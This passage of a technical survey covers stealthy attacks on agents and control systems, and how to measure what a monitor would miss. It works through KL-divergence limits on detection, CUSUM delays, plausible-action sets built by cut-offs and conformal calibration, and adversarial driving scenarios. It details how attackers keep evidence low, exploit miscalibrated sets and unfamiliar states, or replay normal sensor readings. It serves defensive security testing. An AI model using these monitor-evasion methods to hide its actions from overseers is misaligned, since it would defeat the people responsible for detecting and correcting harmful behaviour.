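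The victim could also monitor how the environment responds to its own actions. The hijacked agent influences those responses, even though the rules of the environment haven't changed. Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues show that the shift in the victim's next-state probabilities is never larger than the shift in the hijacked agent's policy, when both are measured by KL divergence or any of several related measures. In simulated sumo, their restricted attackers behaved much less conspicuously than unrestricted ones with the same winning rate.

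In the five-action example, suppose the hostile policy always takes the fifth action and ε is 0.05. This does 0.46 units of extra damage per step and gives about 0.058 nats of evidence, nearly the same as the mild attack described earlier. But ε limits how often the attacker acts, not how unusual its actions are. If the hostile policy takes an action that the normal policy never takes, a monitor that sees actions can be certain of the attack the first time this happens, which takes 100 steps on average when ε is 0.01.

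### Hidden from one known monitor

The conditions so far describe the attack and leave the monitor out. A researcher can instead name a monitor and ask whether it would raise an alarm. For a monitor with a normality score c and a threshold τ, an attack is undetectable in expectation if

E[c under attack] ≥ τ

Requiring an attack to pass the monitor only on average is weak, because the monitor's score varies and such an attack may still cause alarms in many episodes. A stricter requirement limits the probability of an alarm during an episode. Under either requirement, the attack stays hidden only if the attacker knows how the monitor works and the defender doesn't replace it.

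Control engineers have often defined a stealthy attack as one that the χ² detector misses. This detector predicts each sensor reading from a model of the machine and raises an alarm if the squared error is too large to be explained by the usual noise. *Vulnerability Analysis of Nonlinear Control Systems to Stealthy False Data Injection Attacks* (Khazraei and Pajic, 2023) reviews several ways to evade it. For instance, an attacker can sometimes replay sensor readings recorded during normal operation.

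An attack that evades one monitor may not evade another. The agent described earlier that offsets extra uses of the fifth action with extra uses of the first keeps a normal average score while doing 0.41 units of extra damage per step. But it produces 0.66 nats of evidence per step, so a CUSUM monitor tuned to this attack would detect it in about 14 steps.

Bai, Pasqualetti and Gupta (2017) object in *Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems* that results for one class of detector cannot establish the fundamental limits of detection. That is true, but a defender who wants to know whether an installed monitor is good enough should still test it against attacks designed to get past it.

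### Hidden from every monitor

Bai and colleagues call an attack strictly stealthy if no detector is more likely to raise an alarm during the attack than without it. This requires the observations to have the same distribution with and without the attack, so the KL divergence between the two distributions must be zero. In the linear systems they study, where the attacker replaces control commands but does not tamper with the sensors, such an attack does no damage. To study harmful attacks, they need a weaker condition that allows the attack to leave some evidence.

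Let P be the distribution of everything the monitor sees during an attack, and Q the distribution when nobody interferes. The monitor can raise a false alarm, with probability Q(alarm), or miss an attack, with probability P(no alarm). The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality sets a minimum for the sum of the two:

Q(alarm) + P(no alarm) ≥ ½ exp( −KL(P‖Q) )

Patil, Morgenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Path Integral Methods for Synthesizing and Preventing Stealthy Attacks*, use this result to justify KL divergence as a measure of stealth. The proof takes a few lines:

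1. For each possible record x, the monitor either raises an alarm, which adds Q(x) to the sum of errors, or does not, which adds P(x). The sum is therefore at least Σ min(P, Q).
2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, Σ min(P, Q) × Σ max(P, Q) ≥ ( Σ √(PQ) )². The sum of the maxima is at most 2, so the errors add up to at least ½( Σ √(PQ) )².
3. Σ √(PQ) is the average of exp( −½ ln(P/Q) ) during an attack. Because the exponential function is convex, this average is at least exp( −½ KL(P‖Q) ). Squaring it gives the result.

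The proof does not depend on how the monitor decides, so the limit applies to both a simple count of actions and a neural network.

Pinsker's inequality gives another minimum, 1 − √(KL/2), which is better when the divergence is small. Divergence adds up over independent steps, so the mild attack on the five-action agent, at about 0.06 nats per step, gives these minimum values for the sum of the two error probabilities:

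| Steps observed | Total divergence (nats) | Pinsker | Bretagnolle–Huber |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| 25 | 1.5 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| 50 | 3.0 | none | 0.025 |
| 100 | 6.0 | none | 0.001 |

After ten steps, no monitor can bring the sum below 45%. After 100 steps, the inequalities rule out very little, but real monitors may still do much worse than the minimum.

Khazraei and Pajic base their definition on the total divergence. They call an attack ε-stealthy if no monitor's probability of detection ever exceeds its probability of a false alarm by more than ε. *Resiliency of Nonlinear Control Systems to Stealthy Sensor Attacks* (2022) gives the same requirement in terms of the sum of errors, which must never fall below 1 − ε. An attack meets it if

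KL(P‖Q) ≤ ln( 1 / (1 − ε²) )

at all times. This follows from the proof above if the sum of the maxima keeps its exact value, 2 − Σ min(P, Q), instead of being rounded up to 2. The condition is very strict. For ε = 0.1, the attacker may give away only 0.01 nats in total, however long the attack lasts. The mild attack gives away six times as much in its first step.

### Limiting the rate of evidence

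Other definitions let evidence build up but limit how fast it does so. For their setting, in which the defender cannot see the substituted actions, Russo and Proutiere define the information rate as

I = E[ KL( P_attack(s′|s, a) ‖ P_normal(s′|s, a) ) ]

where s is the current state, a is the ordered action and s′ is the next state. The average is over the states and orders that occur during the attack. An attack is ε-stealthy in their sense if I ≤ ε.

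This rate is the I in the lower limit on detection delay, ln(T)/I, where T is the average time between false alarms that the defender accepts. The first n steps of a long attack typically give about nI nats of evidence, which makes the record about e^(nI) times as likely as it would be normally. An alarm during those steps can therefore be at most about e^(nI) times as likely as in n normal steps. In normal steps, its probability can't be much more than n/T, or false alarms would be too frequent. The product, e^(nI) × n/T, stays small until nI is close to ln T, and the factor n makes little difference when T is very large. CUSUM attains this limit if it is given the distributions with and without the attack, so no other monitor can be much faster when false alarms are very rare.

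Bai and colleagues reach a similar condition by starting from a detector's error rates. They call an attack ε-stealthy if no detector that keeps its miss probability below a fixed level can make its false alarm probability fall faster than e^(−εn) as the number of observations n grows. For attacks with stable long-run statistics, this is equivalent to a long-run KL divergence of at most ε per observation.

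Khazraei and Pajic criticise this kind of definition because any constant positive rate eventually leads to detection. The objection matters more for a machine that runs for years than for short tasks. At 0.001 nats per step, detection with one false alarm in 10,000 steps takes about 9,200 steps, and many attacks would be over by then.

A limit on the total does not necessarily prevent damage either. Khazraei and Pajic prove that an attacker with full knowledge of certain systems can drive the machine arbitrarily far off course while keeping ε as close to zero as desired. The attacker must control all the sensors, and the machine must be unstable without its controller but stable with it. While the real machine drifts away, the attacker sends the readings of an imaginary machine that soon settles into normal operation. Each step therefore gives less evidence of the attack than the one before,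 and the total stays small. The attackers in Bai and colleagues' model cannot do this, because they do not control the sensors.

"Every monitor" here means every monitor with the same observations, so one additional sensor that the attacker does not control could expose the drifting machine. The definitions also cover a defender who knows normal behaviour exactly, whereas a monitor trained on a limited number of recordings can only estimate it. Attacks that do not meet these definitions may therefore still go unnoticed in practice.

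KL divergence can also be misleading over short periods, as Patil and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a partially controlled agent takes an otherwise impossible action with probability 0.01 per step and behaves normally the rest of the time. The divergence is infinite, so the inequalities give no useful minimum. Yet over ten steps, there is about a 90% chance that the attacker does nothing, leaving nothing for a monitor to detect.

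### The two directions of the divergence

All these definitions use KL(attack‖normal), which measures the evidence against normal behaviour that builds up during an attack. It controls the delay before an alarm. If the defender fixes the acceptable probability of a miss, it also controls how fast the probability of a false alarm can fall with more observations. Bai and colleagues base their definition on this second fact, which is one half of the Chernoff–Stein lemma.

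The reverse divergence, KL(normal‖attack), measures the evidence against an attack when there is none. By the other half of the lemma, it determines how fast the probability of a miss falls as observations accumulate, when the defender fixes the probability of a false alarm. Patil and colleagues wrongly use KL(attack‖normal) for this case too, although their two inequalities are correct. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality holds for both divergences, so the smaller one gives the stronger lower bound on the sum of the two error probabilities.

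The two divergences differ most when the attacker adds or removes an action. As explained earlier, forcing an action that never normally occurs makes KL(attack‖normal) infinite. Suppose instead that the pump controller normally orders an emergency stop in 1% of steps, and the attacker blocks every stop but otherwise leaves the pattern of actions unchanged. KL(normal‖attack) is then infinite, because a single stop would prove that the attack is not happening. But KL(attack‖normal) is only 0.01 nats per step, because 99% of normal steps have no stop either. A defender who accepts one false alarm in 10,000 steps would need more than 900 steps to notice that the stops had disappeared.

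## Finding plausible actions from records of normal behaviour

To measure how much harm a monitor would miss, a researcher has to work out which actions an attacker could force in each state that the monitor would accept as ordinary. These actions form the plausible action set. The researcher may not have access to the agent's policy, but there is usually a log of what the agent did while nobody interfered.

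### Fitting a behaviour model

Each entry in the log pairs a state with the action the agent took there. If there are only a few states, researchers can estimate each action's probability by counting. If a pump controller chose half speed on 2,500 of its 10,000 visits to a state, the estimated probability of half speed in that state is 0.25. Most systems rarely return to exactly the same state, so researchers train a neural network G to predict the action probabilities, as they do for monitors. This method is called behavioural cloning. Training minimises the average of −ln G(a|s) over the log, where G(a|s) is the probability the network gives to action a in state s. This penalises the network for giving a low probability to an action the agent took. With enough data, the average penalty is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the agent's real frequencies.

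The network almost never gives an action a probability of exactly zero. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (Hewitt, Manning and Liang, 2022) explains why this happens in language models, which predict the next word much as a behaviour model predicts the next action. The training penalty for an observed word grows without limit as its predicted probability approaches zero, so the model keeps a little probability on every word. The paper describes the model's output as a mixture of the true distribution and a nearly uniform one. If the uniform part has a weight of 5% and there are five actions, an action that the agent never takes gets a probability of 1%. The set of plausible actions therefore needs a cut-off, although a rare action that the agent does take may have a probability no higher than that.

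### Three cut-offs

The simplest rule keeps every action whose probability is at least ε. A second rule compares each action with the likeliest one in the same state and keeps it if

G(a|s) / max G ≥ τ

The third keeps the most likely actions, in order, until their probabilities add up to at least a given share, such as 95%. Language models use all three to discard unlikely words before picking the next one, and *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (2026) presents them together as ε-sampling, min-p and top-p.

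In the example with five actions, whose normal probabilities are 0.60, 0.25, 0.10, 0.04 and 0.01, a ratio of 0.1 keeps the three actions with a probability of at least 0.06. A ratio of 0.05 lowers the threshold to 0.03 and keeps four. The most damaging action in the set then does 6 units of damage instead of 3. This doubles the estimate of how much damage an attacker could do in one step, and the log can't be used to determine which ratio is right.

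The rules differ most when the agent is very predictable or very unpredictable. The table shows how many actions each rule keeps in three states.

| Rule | Five-action example | Probabilities 0.96, 0.03, 0.01 | 100 equally likely actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of at least 0.02 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Ratio of at least 0.05 | 4 | 1 | 100 |
| Smallest set with a 95% share | 3 | 1 | 95 |

A minimum probability fails when many actions are reasonable, because each is then unlikely. The share rule drops five of the 100 equally likely actions, even though they are as likely as the ones it keeps. It also drops fairly likely actions when one action dominates. For example, Hewitt and colleagues found that the language model GPT-2 gives "is" a probability of 0.96 after "My name", so a 95% share excludes "was", which is also good English. *Turning Up the Heat* (2024) argues for the ratio rule because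 it adapts to both situations, but at 0.05 it too keeps only the dominant action in the middle column. Hewitt and colleagues prefer to keep a word if its probability is above either a fixed minimum or a minimum that falls as the distribution becomes more spread out.

The ratio rule also serves a different purpose in an algorithm for batch reinforcement learning, which trains an agent from a fixed log without letting it try anything. The agent's estimates of how good an action is can be badly wrong for actions that the log hardly contains, and an agent that looks for the highest estimate tends to pick overestimated actions. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues, 2019) describes discrete batch-constrained Q-learning, which is designed to prevent this. The algorithm fits a behaviour model, discards every action whose ratio is not above τ,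 and chooses the remaining action with the highest estimate. With τ = 0, this is ordinary Q-learning, and as τ approaches 1, the agent imitates the log.

Kazari and colleagues average the logarithm of this ratio to get their normality score. If the attacker and the monitor use the same behaviour model, an attacker who forces only actions with a ratio of at least 0.1 cannot push the average below ln 0.1, or about −2.3. A monitor with a lower threshold would not raise an alarm over any sequence of these actions.

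A ratio rule permanently excludes some actions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that if the recorded policy never takes the best action in some state, batch-constrained Q-learning cannot discover it, no matter how large the log is. This is a drawback when training an agent, but not when looking for hidden attacks, because those attacks have to avoid actions that the recorded policy never takes.

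### Continuous actions

When an action is a force or a speed, the model outputs a probability density, and a minimum density depends on the units. Measuring a movement in centimetres instead of metres divides every density by 100. The ratio to the highest density does not have this problem. For a Gaussian prediction with mean μ and standard deviation σ, a ratio of at least τ means

|a − μ| ≤ σ √( 2 ln(1/τ) )

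For a one-dimensional action, τ = 0.1 gives a set that extends 2.15 standard deviations either side of the mean and contains 97% of normal actions. Using the same τ for a robot that applies nine forces at once would keep only about 13% of its normal actions, because small deviations in nine directions add up and usually bring the density below a tenth of the peak.

Some models, such as diffusion models, produce realistic samples without an explicit density, unlike normalising flows, which can compute the density of any output (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026, *Conformal Prediction for Generative Models via Adaptive Cluster-Based Density Estimation*). Their samples can still serve as candidate actions. The original batch-constrained Q-learning, which Fujimoto and colleagues describe alongside their discrete version, draws N actions from a generative model of the log, adjusts each one within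 a small range, and picks the one with the highest estimated value, where an attacker's version would pick the most harmful one.

The number of samples then acts as a hidden cut-off on how rare an action can be. A kind of action that the agent takes 1% of the time appears among 10 samples at about one step in ten, but among 500 samples at almost every step. Drawing more samples to search more thoroughly therefore also allows rarer actions.

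### Choosing the cut-off by calibration

Conformal prediction chooses the cut-off from the data, so that the set contains the normal action with a frequency that the defender picks in advance. It works with any behaviour model, even a poor one, though a poor model leads to larger sets. The procedure has four steps:

1. Set aside n entries of the log that played no part in training the model.
2. Give each entry a score that is high when the model did not expect the recorded action, for example 1 − G(a|s).
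3. Sort the scores and take the k-th smallest as the limit q, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up and α is the acceptable frequency of misses.
4. In a new state, keep every action whose score is at most q.

The guarantee holds because the score of a new entry from the same source as the n old ones is equally likely to have any of the n + 1 ranks. The score therefore falls at or below the k-th smallest old score with probability at least k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α.

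Suppose the defender sets aside 99 entries from the five-action example, in which the agent took the first action 60 times, the second 25 times, the third 10 times, the fourth 3 times and the fifth once. The actions' scores are 0.40, 0.75, 0.90, 0.96 and 0.99. For α = 0.1, k is 90 and the 90th smallest score is 0.90, so the set contains the three actions with a probability of at least 0.10. For α = 0.02, k is 98 and the limit rises to 0.96, so the set also includes the fourth action. For α = 0.005, k would be 100, which is more than the number of entries, so the set must include every action, as it must for any guarantee above 99% with 99 entries.

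With this score, conformal prediction is a minimum-probability rule whose minimum comes from data. The same steps can calibrate the ratio or the cumulative share, and they also work for models that only produce samples. *Probabilistic Conformal Prediction Using Conditional Random Samples* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2022) uses the distance from the recorded value to the nearest of K samples as the score. The set then consists of a ball around each sample, with the calibrated distance as the radius. In the earlier example of turns around an obstacle, the balls would cluster on the left and right and could leave out the middle.

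Yang and colleagues explain that when all the balls are the same size, a ball around a stray sample is as large as one in a dense region, so the set extends into places where normal behaviour is rare. They group the samples into clusters and fit an ellipsoid to each, which generally gives smaller sets. The difference in size matters more for a security test than the average suggests, because an attacker would look for the most harmful part of the set.

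The guarantee limits how often normal actions fall outside the set. It says nothing about how many harmful actions are inside.

### Action sets for robots

Much of the practical experience with these sets comes from robots that follow instructions. In *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023), a language model proposes four possible next steps, the program adds "an option not listed here", and the model gives each option a probability. Conformal prediction then removes the unlikely options. If one is left, the robot carries it out, and if several are left, it asks a person. Here the sets have to contain the action the user wanted rather than the one the agent normally takes, but the calculation is the same.

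Ren and colleagues compared this with an uncalibrated share rule in a task where a robot arm sorted toy food. They adjusted the share rule until both methods planned correctly in 76% of trials, which required a nominal share of only 58%. The calibrated sets then had 1.72 options on average and led to a request for help at 58% of steps, against 2.04 options and 72% of steps for the share rule. With a nominal share of 75%, the share rule would have led the robot to ask for help at 87% of steps. The language model's probabilities were clearly miscalibrated, so a cut-off chosen without calibration would have been a guess.

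A guarantee for each step is weak over a long task. If each step's set contains the normal action 99% of the time and misses are independent, about 40% of normal 50-step episodes include at least one action outside its set. Ren and colleagues therefore calibrate on whole tasks. They score each task by the lowest probability the model gave to any correct step and set the cut-off from those scores. *CoFineLLM* (2025) also builds its sets from complete plans.

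Calibrating on whole tasks makes the sets more permissive. *CPNav* (Chen, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach for a robot that searches unfamiliar homes for an object such as a bed. A program proposes movements that avoid collisions, and a vision-language model scores them between 0 and 1. To keep a complete successful route in at least 70% of searches, the filter had to accept every movement that scored at least 0.06. With this lenient filter, the robot found its target in 86% of searches in one set of simulated homes, compared with 81% without the filter and 77% with the uncalibrated share rule.

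In *ENCP*, Feliren, Asyhari and Saputra (2026) measured how large the sets of actions become for programs that follow written directions through scanned buildings. With a target of 90%, calibrating on individual steps gave one program sets averaging 2.6 actions, which contained the correct action only 85.4% of the time. Calibrating on the worst step of each episode raised this to 96.5%, but the sets grew to 6.7 actions. Feliren and colleagues attribute the shortfall to treating steps from the same route as independent, but they also tested in buildings that were not in the calibration data, which may explain much of it. When they drew the calibration and test episodes from the same pool, their method's sets contained every correct action of an episode almost exactly as often as intended.

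These guarantees also depend on how many tasks the researcher recorded. A calibration set can, by chance, give a cut-off that is too strict for all later tasks. To be 99% sure of missing no more than 30% of routes, Chen and colleagues calibrated on 500 episodes with a target of missing at most 25%.

### Where the records mislead

A log may be missing a legitimate action. In 100 visits to the five-action state, there is a 37% chance that the agent never takes the fifth action. If that action is an emergency stop, a set of plausible actions without it would cause a false alarm when the agent most needs to act. A researcher using the set would also underestimate the possible harm, because a monitor that accepts emergency stops would let an attacker force one.

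Poor calibration is a particular risk in states that the agent seldom visits. A 90% guarantee is an average over all states, so it still holds if the set contains the normal action 95% of the time in ordinary states but never in the unusual states that make up 5% of the log. Overconfidence can cause these misses. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (2026) notes that ratio and share rules depend on how sharply a model's probabilities are peaked. Squaring the five probabilities and rescaling them to sum to one would preserve their order, but a ratio of 0.05 would then keep two actions instead of four. A network that is too uncertain makes the opposite error and admits nearly every action.

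An attacker can exploit this by driving the system into unfamiliar states, where the conformal guarantee no longer holds because it assumes that new states come from the same source as the recorded ones. *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction* (2025) acknowledges the same problem for a robot that is still learning, whose changing policy takes it to different states.

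One precaution is to apply the cut-off to the joint probability of the state and the action, as *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* (2020) does. An action with a 60% probability in a state that makes up one in 100,000 entries has a joint probability of 0.000006, so a cut-off of 0.0001 rejects it. The cut-off also rejects every other action in that state, so these rejections show a lack of data and don't prove an attack. A cut-off that is too low keeps unreliable estimates, and one that is too high discards most of the log.

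When the behaviour model lacks relevant context, the set of plausible actions can leave out normal actions and include abnormal ones. Suppose a pump runs at full speed only when firefighters open a hydrant, which happens in one step out of 500. A model with no information about hydrants gives full speed a probability of 0.2% at all times. A minimum probability of 1% then excludes full speed even when a hydrant is open, while a minimum of 0.1% includes it even when all hydrants are closed. Ren and colleagues note a similar limitation, that their guarantee assumes the text given to the language model describes all the relevant objects. For a security test, the researcher should fit the model to the information that the monitor has, because a model with more information could exclude actions that the monitor would accept.

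Logs can also contain abnormal behaviour. Fujimoto and colleagues recorded an agent that took random actions 20% of the time in four episodes out of five, so that the log would cover more possibilities. If the five-action agent had acted this way, about 16% of the entries in its log would be random. The fifth action's estimated probability would rise from 1% to 4%, and the first action's would fall from 60% to 54%. The ratio of the fifth to the first would then be 0.075, so a cut-off of 0.05 would keep all five actions. An attack already under way during recording would have a similar effect. Calibration does not help, because it guarantees coverage of whatever is in the log, including abnormal behaviour.

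### Plausible actions in implausible sequences

Even a perfect set of plausible actions restricts only single actions, not sequences of them. With a ratio of 0.1, the third action is in the set at every step, so an attacker could force it every time. The normal policy takes it one time in ten, so each forced step gives a monitor looking for this attack ln 10 ≈ 2.3 nats of evidence. Two steps turn even odds of an attack into 100 to 1. A CUSUM monitor set to allow one false alarm in 10,000 steps raises the alarm after about four steps, when the attack has done around 8 units of extra damage.

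As with the fifth action earlier, a milder attack does more total harm. Raising the third action's probability from 0.10 to 0.20 and lowering the first's from 0.60 to 0.50 adds only 0.3 units of damage and 0.05 nats of evidence per step. Detection therefore takes about 190 steps, and the extra damage reaches about 58 units. The plausible set does not distinguish this attack from the stronger one.

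The order of actions matters as well. Suppose an agent steers left and right equally often but repeats its previous choice 90% of the time. A model that conditions on the previous action gives a change of direction a probability of 0.1 and a ratio of 0.1/0.9 ≈ 0.11, so a cut-off of 0.1 always permits it. An attacker could then make the agent change direction at every step. Left and right would still be equally common and each move would be plausible, but every change would add another 2.3 nats to the total of a monitor that tracks the order.

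Information theory describes normal sequences by their total probability. According to *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), the log-probability per step of a typical sequence is close to minus the entropy rate, which is the average surprise per step. In the five-action example, the average surprise is 1.06 nats, so 100 normal steps have a log-probability of about −106, with a standard deviation of 8. Repeating the third action 100 times gives a log-probability of −230. Repeating the first action 100 times gives −51, which is nearly seven standard deviations above the average. The agent would almost never produce this last sequence, even though it is the most probable single sequence and each action in it is the most plausible one available.

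A typical log-probability does not prove that behaviour is normal either. The agent described earlier that balances extra uses of the fifth action with extra uses of the first would pass this test too, because its average surprise is normal. A monitor therefore needs information about how actions combine. *Detecting Anomalous Agent Decision Sequences Based on Offline Imitation Learning* (Wang, Erfani and colleagues, 2024) learns two features from normal records, one for how good each action is and one for how the actions in a sequence are related.

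## Finding plausible actions from goals, physical limits and rules

Records of past behaviour help little when an agent is new, when every task is different, or when the defender would excuse a rare action that had a good reason. The plausible action set then has to come from the agent's goals, physical limits or written rules.

### Actions nearly as good as the best

A defender may not know how often a pump controller uses each speed, but does know the pump's purpose and could accept any speed that serves it almost as well as the best one. In *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Tang, Modi and colleagues (2020) study sets of near-best actions in medicine, where a program offers a doctor several treatments of similar value instead of one recommendation. They use the term "set-valued policy" for a rule that assigns such a set to every state.

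The obvious definition compares two returns. V\*(s) is the highest expected return from state s, and Q\*(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a once and acting optimally afterwards. An action belongs to the set if

Q\*(s, a) ≥ (1 − ζ) V\*(s)

where ζ is the share of the return that the defender is willing to lose. The rule assumes that V\* is not negative.

In the five-action example, suppose the actions earn rewards of 10, 9, 7, 4 and 0 per step. With a discount factor of 0.9, the best possible return is 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100. Taking a worse action once and the best one from then on gives 99, 97, 94 or 90. A 5% margin therefore keeps the first three actions.

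But an attacker can force the third action at every step, which reduces the return to 70, a loss of 30% instead of 5%. This happens because Q\* is defined for optimal behaviour after the current step, while the attacker uses the same margin again at every later step. If each step may lose up to ζV\*, the discounted total can reach ζV\*/(1 − γ). With a discount factor of 0.99, the best return is 1,000 and even the fifth action, taken once, still gives 990. The 5% margin therefore allows all five actions, and an attacker who always forces the fifth reduces the return to zero.

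Tang and colleagues correct this by replacing Q\* with Qπ, the return if every later step takes the worst action in its set. Any sequence of permitted actions then loses at most a fraction ζ of the best return. However, a set with this property may not exist. In the example, if the set contains only the first action, the second is worth 99 and the third 97, so both belong in it. But adding them lets an attacker force the third action forever, which reduces the value of even the first to 10 + 0.9 × 70 = 73, so none of them belongs. Tang and colleagues prove that there is exactly one solution if rewards are never negative and the system never returns to an earlier state. Including the time in the description of the state guarantees the second condition.

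A more cautious rule always has a solution when rewards are not negative. It assumes that every later state has already lost the full margin:

r(s, a) + γ(1 − ζ) E[V\*(s′)] ≥ (1 − ζ) V\*(s)

Here r is the immediate reward and s′ is the next state. In the example, an action must earn at least (1 − ζ) × 10 per step. A margin of 5% keeps only the best action, while 10% keeps the first two. An attacker who always forces the second then causes a loss of exactly 10%.

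Tang and colleagues found that the one-step rule also failed in practice. In a grid game where an agent crosses a frozen lake, the rule exceeded the permitted loss when the margin was below 4%.

They also tested their method on hospital records of 20,940 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each treatment combined one of five amounts of intravenous fluid with one of five doses of a drug that raises blood pressure. With a margin of 5%, half of the patient states had more than one acceptable treatment. Two statistical methods estimated the return at 3% and 8% below that of the estimated best policy. These estimates assume that choices are spread over the whole set of acceptable treatments, so they don't measure the effect of an attacker who picks the worst one.

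The only reward in this test was survival. The sets sometimes treated very high doses as equivalent to no treatment. Tang and colleagues suggest this may be because some patients were so ill that neither changed the outcome. A value-based set limits only the harm that the reward measures, so a monitor based on survival alone would let an attacker swap a very high dose for no treatment, or the reverse.

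### Consequences that could have happened anyway

When the defender sees only the effects of actions, as in Russo and Proutiere's setting, an attacker cannot safely substitute an action ā that could lead to a state the ordered action a could never produce. Russo and Proutiere therefore require that

P(s′ | s, ā) = 0 whenever P(s′ | s, a) = 0

Mathematicians call this absolute continuity. Without it, a single observation can prove that something interfered.

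Suppose half speed raises the water by 2, 3 or 4 cm in a minute, with equal probability, and low speed raises it by 2 or 3 cm. An attacker may replace half speed with low speed, because half speed can also produce either of those rises. Replacing low speed with half speed breaks the condition, because it could raise the water by 4 cm, which is impossible at low speed.

A defender can still detect an attack that meets the condition. Replacing half speed with low speed gives ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41 nats of evidence per step, so a defender who accepts one false alarm in 10,000 steps needs about 23 steps to detect the attack.

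How much the condition excludes depends on the noise in the system. If the system is perfectly predictable, each action has one possible result, and the attacker may only substitute actions with the same result, which achieves nothing. If the disturbances follow a bell curve, any water level is possible after any action, so the condition excludes nothing. A substitution that moves the water level by ten standard deviations would satisfy the condition, although it gives 50 nats of evidence in one step. Russo and Proutiere therefore combine the condition with a limit on the evidence per step.

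### Limits that depend on the situation

A false reading or a substituted command may be believable in one situation and absurd in another. McMahan and colleagues allow for this by giving the attacker a separate set of feasible manipulations at each exchange between the victim and its environment:

- B(s) contains the states into which the attacker can change the true state s.
- B(s, o) contains the false observations it can show when the state is s and the true observation is o.
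- B(s, o, a) contains the actions it can substitute when the victim has chosen a after seeing o.

A fourth set covers rewards in the same way. If the attacker cannot interfere with an action, B(s, o, a) contains only a itself.

McMahan and colleagues illustrate the idea with a victim that has 20 steps to cross a ten-by-ten grid from one corner to the opposite one. It earns 1 for each step that ends at the goal and loses 20 each time it enters a cell of lava. The defender watches most of the grid, but the attacker can do anything in two unmonitored areas near the other corners. Without interference, the victim earns 3. Giving it false observations reduced its score to −100, and replacing its actions reduced it to −160. Moving the victim directly reduced the score only to 0, because the victim left the lava as soon as it could. A victim that knew where the unmonitored areas were could walk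 between them and still earn 3.

The framework does not specify how to find the sets of plausible actions. A researcher can use actions that pass a cut-off on a behaviour model, near-optimal actions, or actions that satisfy absolute continuity. The mathematics of the attack is the same in each case, so the choice of sets largely determines how dangerous the attacker appears.

### Test vehicles that drive credibly

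Developers of self-driving cars have long faced a similar problem. Recorded traffic contains few near-crashes, so they simulate other vehicles that deliberately create danger. They learn little from a simulated crash if the other vehicle moved in a way no driver would, or if nobody could have avoided the crash. The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) describes the central difficulty as finding scenes that expose failures but could occur in real traffic.

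Rempe, Philion and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior*, present STRIVE, a method that takes eight-second scenes of real traffic, keeps the first two seconds and changes the rest. A neural network trained on real driving represents each vehicle's future path as a short list of numbers and estimates how likely that list is. STRIVE searches for numbers that make some vehicle collide with the tested car, with a penalty for unlikely ones. A simple physical model of steering and acceleration then turns the numbers into motion, so even an improbable path is physically possible.

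STRIVE made a simple rule-based driving program crash in 27.4% of scenes, compared with 1.2% before it changed them. For 86.8% of these crashes, a further search found a path that would have avoided the collision. In a separate test against a car that replayed its recorded route, STRIVE's attacking vehicles accelerated about half as hard on average as those from a method that used the physical model but not the learned one (0.98 against 2.00 m/s²). They also left the drivable area less often (10.8% of cases against 16.5%). Their paths were much more likely according to the learned model, but that is a weak test because STRIVE uses the same model to choose them.

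In STRIVE, Rempe and colleagues penalize vehicles for departing from normal traffic, but they reduce the penalty almost to zero for whichever vehicle is closest to a collision. The training data contained no collisions, so a large penalty made them hard to produce. As a result, the vehicle that causes the crash is limited mostly by physics, while the others stay close to normal traffic.

*FREA* (Chen, Lei and colleagues, 2024) trains an attacking vehicle to create danger that the tested car can still escape. A neural network learns from recorded simulations which situations leave the tested car some way to avoid a collision. The attacker earns a reward for creating danger only if an escape exists both before and after its move. Otherwise, it learns to restore one. At simulated junctions in one town, a skilled driving program collided in 5% of runs, compared with 37.5% when the attacker had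 no such limit. The proportion of situations with no escape fell only from 36% to 31%. The attacking vehicles also tended to break traffic rules, since a manoeuvre that leaves room for escape can still be one few drivers would make.

In *SaFeR*, Cui, Liang and colleagues (2026) require an attacking vehicle to drive normally and leave the tested car a way to avoid a crash. They divide acceleration and turning into 63 levels each, which gives 3,969 possible moves, and train a network on real traffic to predict the next move. At each step, the attacking vehicle may use only the 20 most likely moves. Among these, it picks the one that brings it closest to the tested car, unless that move would make a crash unavoidable.

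Cui and colleagues compared this method with FREA and with *Adv-BMT* (2025), which starts from an imagined collision, works backwards to generate the movements leading up to it, and then discards unrealistic ones. The table shows their results on 1,000 scenes from the Waymo driving dataset. The collision rate is for a car that replays its recorded route without reacting. The solution rate measures how well a driving program that reacts can avoid a crash. The last two columns measure how far the attacker's speeds and accelerations differ from those in real traffic, where 0 is a perfect match.

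| Method | Collision rate | Solution rate | Speed difference | Acceleration difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FREA | 53.6% | 71.9% | 0.213 | 0.566 |
| Adv-BMT | 91.5% | 32.4% | 0.251 | 0.603 |
| SaFeR | 76.1% | 86.5% | 0.161 | 0.499 |

Adv-BMT causes the most collisions, but the reacting program could avoid relatively few of them. Cui and colleagues conclude that most were unavoidable, which is too strong, because a better driver might have avoided them. SaFeR also had an advantage in the solution rate, because the reacting program had produced some of the data from which SaFeR learned which crashes are avoidable. The realism measures compare overall distributions, so they would not detect ordinary accelerations in a strange order.

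SaFeR's collision rate depended heavily on the number of moves permitted. With the ten most likely moves, it was 20.3%. Doubling the set to twenty raised it to 76.1% with almost no loss of realism. Allowing 50 moves raised it only to 79.4% and tripled the speed difference to 0.495. A researcher who tested only ten moves would have greatly underestimated how often realistic driving can cause collisions.

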